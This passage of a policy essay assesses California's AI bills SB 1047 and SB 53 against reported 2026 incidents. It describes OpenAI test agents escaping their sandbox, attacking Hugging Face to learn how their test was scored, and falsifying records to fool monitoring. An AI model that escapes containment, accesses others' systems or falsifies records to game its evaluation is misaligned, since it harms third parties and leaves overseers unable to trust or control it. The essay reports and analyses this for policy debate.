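Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers by September 2026, when Newsom signed the two auditing bills. People could use these incidents to check some of what both sides had said about SB 1047, so each side began to have the kind of track record that Alvin Goldman valued.

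### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

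For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer data. There is no sign that they hurt anyone or caused damage close to $500 million, the bill's threshold for critical harm.

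Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which had supported SB 1047. OpenAI invited them in, limited what they could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. They spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, though they said the agents were often unreliable. Their exact figures may therefore be somewhat off. But OpenAI and Hugging Face had both announced the attack themselves, so we don't have to rely on the investigators to know that it happened.

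Some security professionals thought the incident showed poor engineering more than dangerous AI. *AIPolitics 25* quotes one as saying "you failed to build the sandbox correctly, so of course it escaped". (A sandbox is a closed environment for testing software.) This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it does little to discredit the bill's supporters. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig had warned in 2024 that AI companies had strong financial reasons to cut corners, and a duty of reasonable care is meant to discourage this sort of mistake.

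### Six predictions and how they turned out

| Prediction | Who made it, in 2024 | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some severe dangers from AI may arrive within years, not decades | Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig, 7 August | Borne out for hacking, untested for weapons |
| Serious misuse of AI in biology or hacking is perhaps one to three years away | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 21 August | Untested: the period runs to August 2027 |
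| Congress will not act in time | Amodei, 21 August | Borne out so far |
| The bill's supporters underestimate how hard the next steps in AI will be | Yann LeCun, September | Not borne out |
| State regulation will drive AI engineers and founders out of California | Jason Kwon of OpenAI, 21 August | Untested for SB 1047; no sign of it under SB 53 |
| Small, specialised models may prove as dangerous as large ones | Newsom, 29 September | Untested |

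The four professors were right that AI systems would soon be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), says that once-hypothetical risks are now "serious, documented concerns". The co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's panel and now works for Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the earliest critics of SB 1047, advised on the report and has since joined OpenAI. The report therefore had contributors from outside the bill's supporters, though advisers do not necessarily agree with every sentence of a report.

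Amodei's forecast about misuse is harder to judge. The July attack does not count, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In September 2026 Newsom referred to several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, but he gave no details. An attempt alone does not show that AI brought anyone closer to having a weapon.

LeCun's view of how difficult progress would be has held up badly. Ziosi describes "striking advances" in fields from mathematics to coding during the year after SB 53 became law.

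Many other opponents had made no forecast. Zoe Lofgren wrote in August 2024 that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties, and there was still little two years later. Calling a risk hypothetical describes the evidence at the time, but it is a mistake to assume that the evidence will not change or that legislators will have time to act once it does.

Amodei's prediction about Congress has held up. Despite Lofgren's assurance on the day of the veto, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in September 2026. Congress seldom passes major technology laws, so this was an easy prediction and is only slight evidence of Amodei's judgement. But it mattered a great deal to the argument, because much of the opposition to SB 1047 had relied on the federal government to regulate AI.

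There is little evidence on whether companies have left California. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, from September 2026, counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state. The governor's office gave the same figure in June 2025, before SB 53 passed, so it may not be a new count. SB 53 is also much lighter than SB 1047 and had been in force for less than nine months when the order was issued.

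Newsom's warning about small models remains reasonable, but the known incidents involved some of the largest AI companies, which SB 1047 was written to cover. This could be partly because incidents at large companies are more likely to be noticed. Those companies have staff who can trace an incident and journalists who ask about it, while someone misusing a small model at home does not.

The veto left the biggest economic forecasts untested. Zeff (2025) recalls in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* that technology leaders had warned SB 1047 would stifle America's AI boom. Daniel Kokotajlo had predicted it would not. The boom continued, but without the bill, so its continuation supports neither prediction.

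### How much credit the supporters earned

Supporters had warned of several disasters, and it is easy to remember only the warning that came closest to what happened. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement Wiener's office released after the veto, listed three dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, and "automated crime". The last, which is also the vaguest, best fits the July attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would probably have broken the federal law against computer hacking.

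A rough calculation shows how much the attack should change a listener's mind. Suppose the listener thought in 2024 that the supporters and their critics were equally likely to understand AI better. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that an incident like July's had a 60 percent chance of happening by late 2026 if the supporters were right about AI, and a 20 percent chance if the critics were. The attack then triples the odds in the supporters' favour, so the listener should now be 75 percent confident that the supporters understood AI better.

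That is a large change, but the listener should make it only once, because Bengio, Wiener and the Center for AI Safety all gave similar warnings and drew on much of the same research. A single attack does not confirm each of them separately. The attack is also evidence about what AI can do, and someone who was right about that could still be wrong about audits, liability or the cost of complying with a law.

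### Whether either law required a report

SB 53 was in force in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The table compares SB 53's definition of an incident, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the definition in the final text of SB 1047 from the California Legislature.

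| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for every incident | It demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm | None: each type has its own conditions |
| Scale of harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Model out of control | Acts on its own, other than at a user's request | Causes death or injury |
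| Model parameters | Theft, escape or unauthorised access | Theft, tampering or unauthorised access that results in death or injury |
| Failed safeguards | Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | Not a separate type |
| Deception | Not a separate type | Model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
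| Harm on the scale above | Unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable it | Any that results from a catastrophic risk |

Most incidents count under SB 53 only if somebody is hurt. Late in the 2025 session, lawmakers limited some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis. Nobody was hurt in July, so only the clause on deception could have required OpenAI to report to the state.

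SB 53 makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED was probably oversimplifying when it wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the records the researchers checked, because the agents mistakenly expected the scoring system to read those records. This was arguably an attempt to defeat monitoring. Snow gave his opinion sixteen days before that finding came out. He may still have been right, because OpenAI could reply that minor falsification in a test did not show a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

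SB 1047's definition of an incident had no exception for tests. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and the controls meant to contain them failed, so the attack fits two of the bill's types of incident. OpenAI has not said what the models cost to train, but they presumably exceeded the bill's thresholds.

It is hard to judge whether the attack met the condition that an incident must demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the attack only revealed an existing risk, and that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, although the bill also covered very damaging crimes by a model acting with little oversight, whatever the target. The state could have answered that hundreds of agents attacking a real company are more likely to do enormous damage than the same agents inside a sandbox. The state's reading seems better. Even a company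 that was unsure would have had good reason to report, since sending a report costs less than defending a lawsuit.

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress, so he was not neutral, but the bill's text mostly supports his claim.

A report might not have achieved much in this case. The bill gave developers 72 hours after learning of an incident to report it to the Attorney General. OpenAI publicly admitted the attack about a week after it ended, so the Attorney General would perhaps have heard a few days before everyone else.

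Earlier incidents better support the bill's reporting rule. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that month. The hijacking became public only in September. If those events were serious enough to meet the bill's condition, the state would have known about the problem well before the attack on Hugging Face. It is far from certain that they were, because it is harder to argue that taking over one website raises the risk of a $500 million disaster.

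### Whether SB 1047 could have prevented the attack

SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except for "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI could therefore still have run its hacking test. A court might later have decided that running the test with the filters off and an insecure sandbox was not reasonable, but only after Hugging Face had been harmed.

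Other duties would have applied even before training began, with no such exception. Developers would have had to protect their models against misuse and take reasonable care to stop them from posing unreasonable risks. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked whether they complied. Nathan Calvin, who worked on the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and is now Encode's general counsel, told Mission Local that the bill would have required companies to take further measures against "loss-of-control incidents".

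An auditor might well have asked OpenAI how it kept thousands of agents apart. But the first annual audits might not have been finished by July, and the agents got out through a software flaw that nobody had known about. An auditor checking whether the company followed its own safety protocol would probably not have found the flaw.

The kill switch would have helped even less. The agents were running on OpenAI's own systems, so the company could presumably have stopped them if it had realised what they were doing. But it did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had ended the attack.

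The threat of a penalty under SB 1047 might have made OpenAI more careful. The maximum for a first violation that harmed property would have been more than $10 million for a newly trained model, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The state would still have had to prove that OpenAI had broken one of its duties under the bill, not just that something had gone wrong.

A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have moved state AI policy forward by very roughly two years. This may be the best argument that the veto was a mistake, because officials and auditors would have had time to learn before the incidents began. But nobody can check it, and it leaves out the research, open models and startups the bill would have discouraged. Judging whether the law would have been worth having requires comparing those losses with the incidents it would have prevented, and because of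 the veto, nobody observed either.

The attack also exposed a difficulty for any law that requires companies to test for dangerous abilities, as SB 1047 would have, because OpenAI's agents escaped during such a test. A law that leads to more testing must also make sure that companies test safely.

### What the two sides said afterwards

Wiener told Mission Local that critics had called him and his allies "doomers" and their warnings science fiction, and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was right about the critics who had thought such incidents were fantasy or very far off. Other critics had objected to the bill's thresholds, its effect on open models or its liability rules, and the attack was not evidence against those objections.

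Mission Local also contacted the members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto the bill. Most declined to comment or did not reply. Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna again called for federal regulation, though Congress had failed to provide it two years earlier. He wanted an AI safety institute to oversee reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, and called reinforcement learning "the exact issue" behind the attack. This is plausible, since a model rewarded for high scores may learn to cheat the scoring system.

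OpenAI changed its position more. In 2024 Kwon objected to any state taking on this role, but after the attack the company's leaders publicly called on California to strengthen SB 53.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson defended his record by pointing to the law, which she said was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

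### Newsom's order and the November report

Newsom began that update on 18 September 2026. In his order, the Governor of California asked state agencies to report by 16 November on whether four changes to the law were feasible and likely to work:

- Independent verifiers would work on site at large AI companies.
- Outsiders would check the safety frameworks and risk assessments that SB 53 requires.
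- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an independent verifier would keep checking that it worked.
- Companies would have to report a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the kind that had recently come to light.

The order itself imposed none of these rules. Its stated reasons were the recent hacks (some "undetected for months"), the apparent attempts to make bioweapons, and the lack of federal action. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, noted that the bill Newsom vetoed had included the kill switch and outside audits. The two laws he had just signed set standards for outside evaluators but did not require companies to use them.

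Newsom's change of course is weaker evidence that the bill's supporters were right than it looks. He was responding to publicly reported incidents, so by Goldman's reasoning his agreement adds little to the evidence from the incidents themselves. He was also a likely presidential candidate at a time of public alarm about AI. His position changed less than the headlines suggested, because in his veto message he had accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe and had not criticised the audits or the shutdown requirement.

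The state's recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names four experts who advised on them:

- Jason Goldman, who worked on products at Google and Twitter, was the first person to serve as the White House's chief digital officer.
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems for AI.
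- Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, is a former acting director of the White House science office.
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

None of them had led the panel that Newsom appointed in 2024.

Several of the recommendations closely resemble SB 1047. Companies would have to submit to independent safety testing, report more incidents and have a verified procedure for shutting down their models. The outside checks would be more demanding than the vetoed bill's annual audit, because they would cover every stage from training to use.

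Other recommendations go well beyond SB 1047. The state would set minimum safety standards, whereas SB 1047 would have let each developer write its own protocol. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, while under SB 1047 the Attorney General would have had to ask a court. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 set no such limit and only required a developer's protocol to explain how its tests dealt with the possibility that a model could help create another dangerous one.

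The proposed standards would apply to all AI developers. This would address Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 did not cover small models, but depending on what the standards require, it could also burden the startups and open-source developers that the bill's opponents wanted to protect.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker had already introduced a bill on one of the proposals. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies could devote to recursive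 self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. The companies would also have to produce independently verified safety reports every month.
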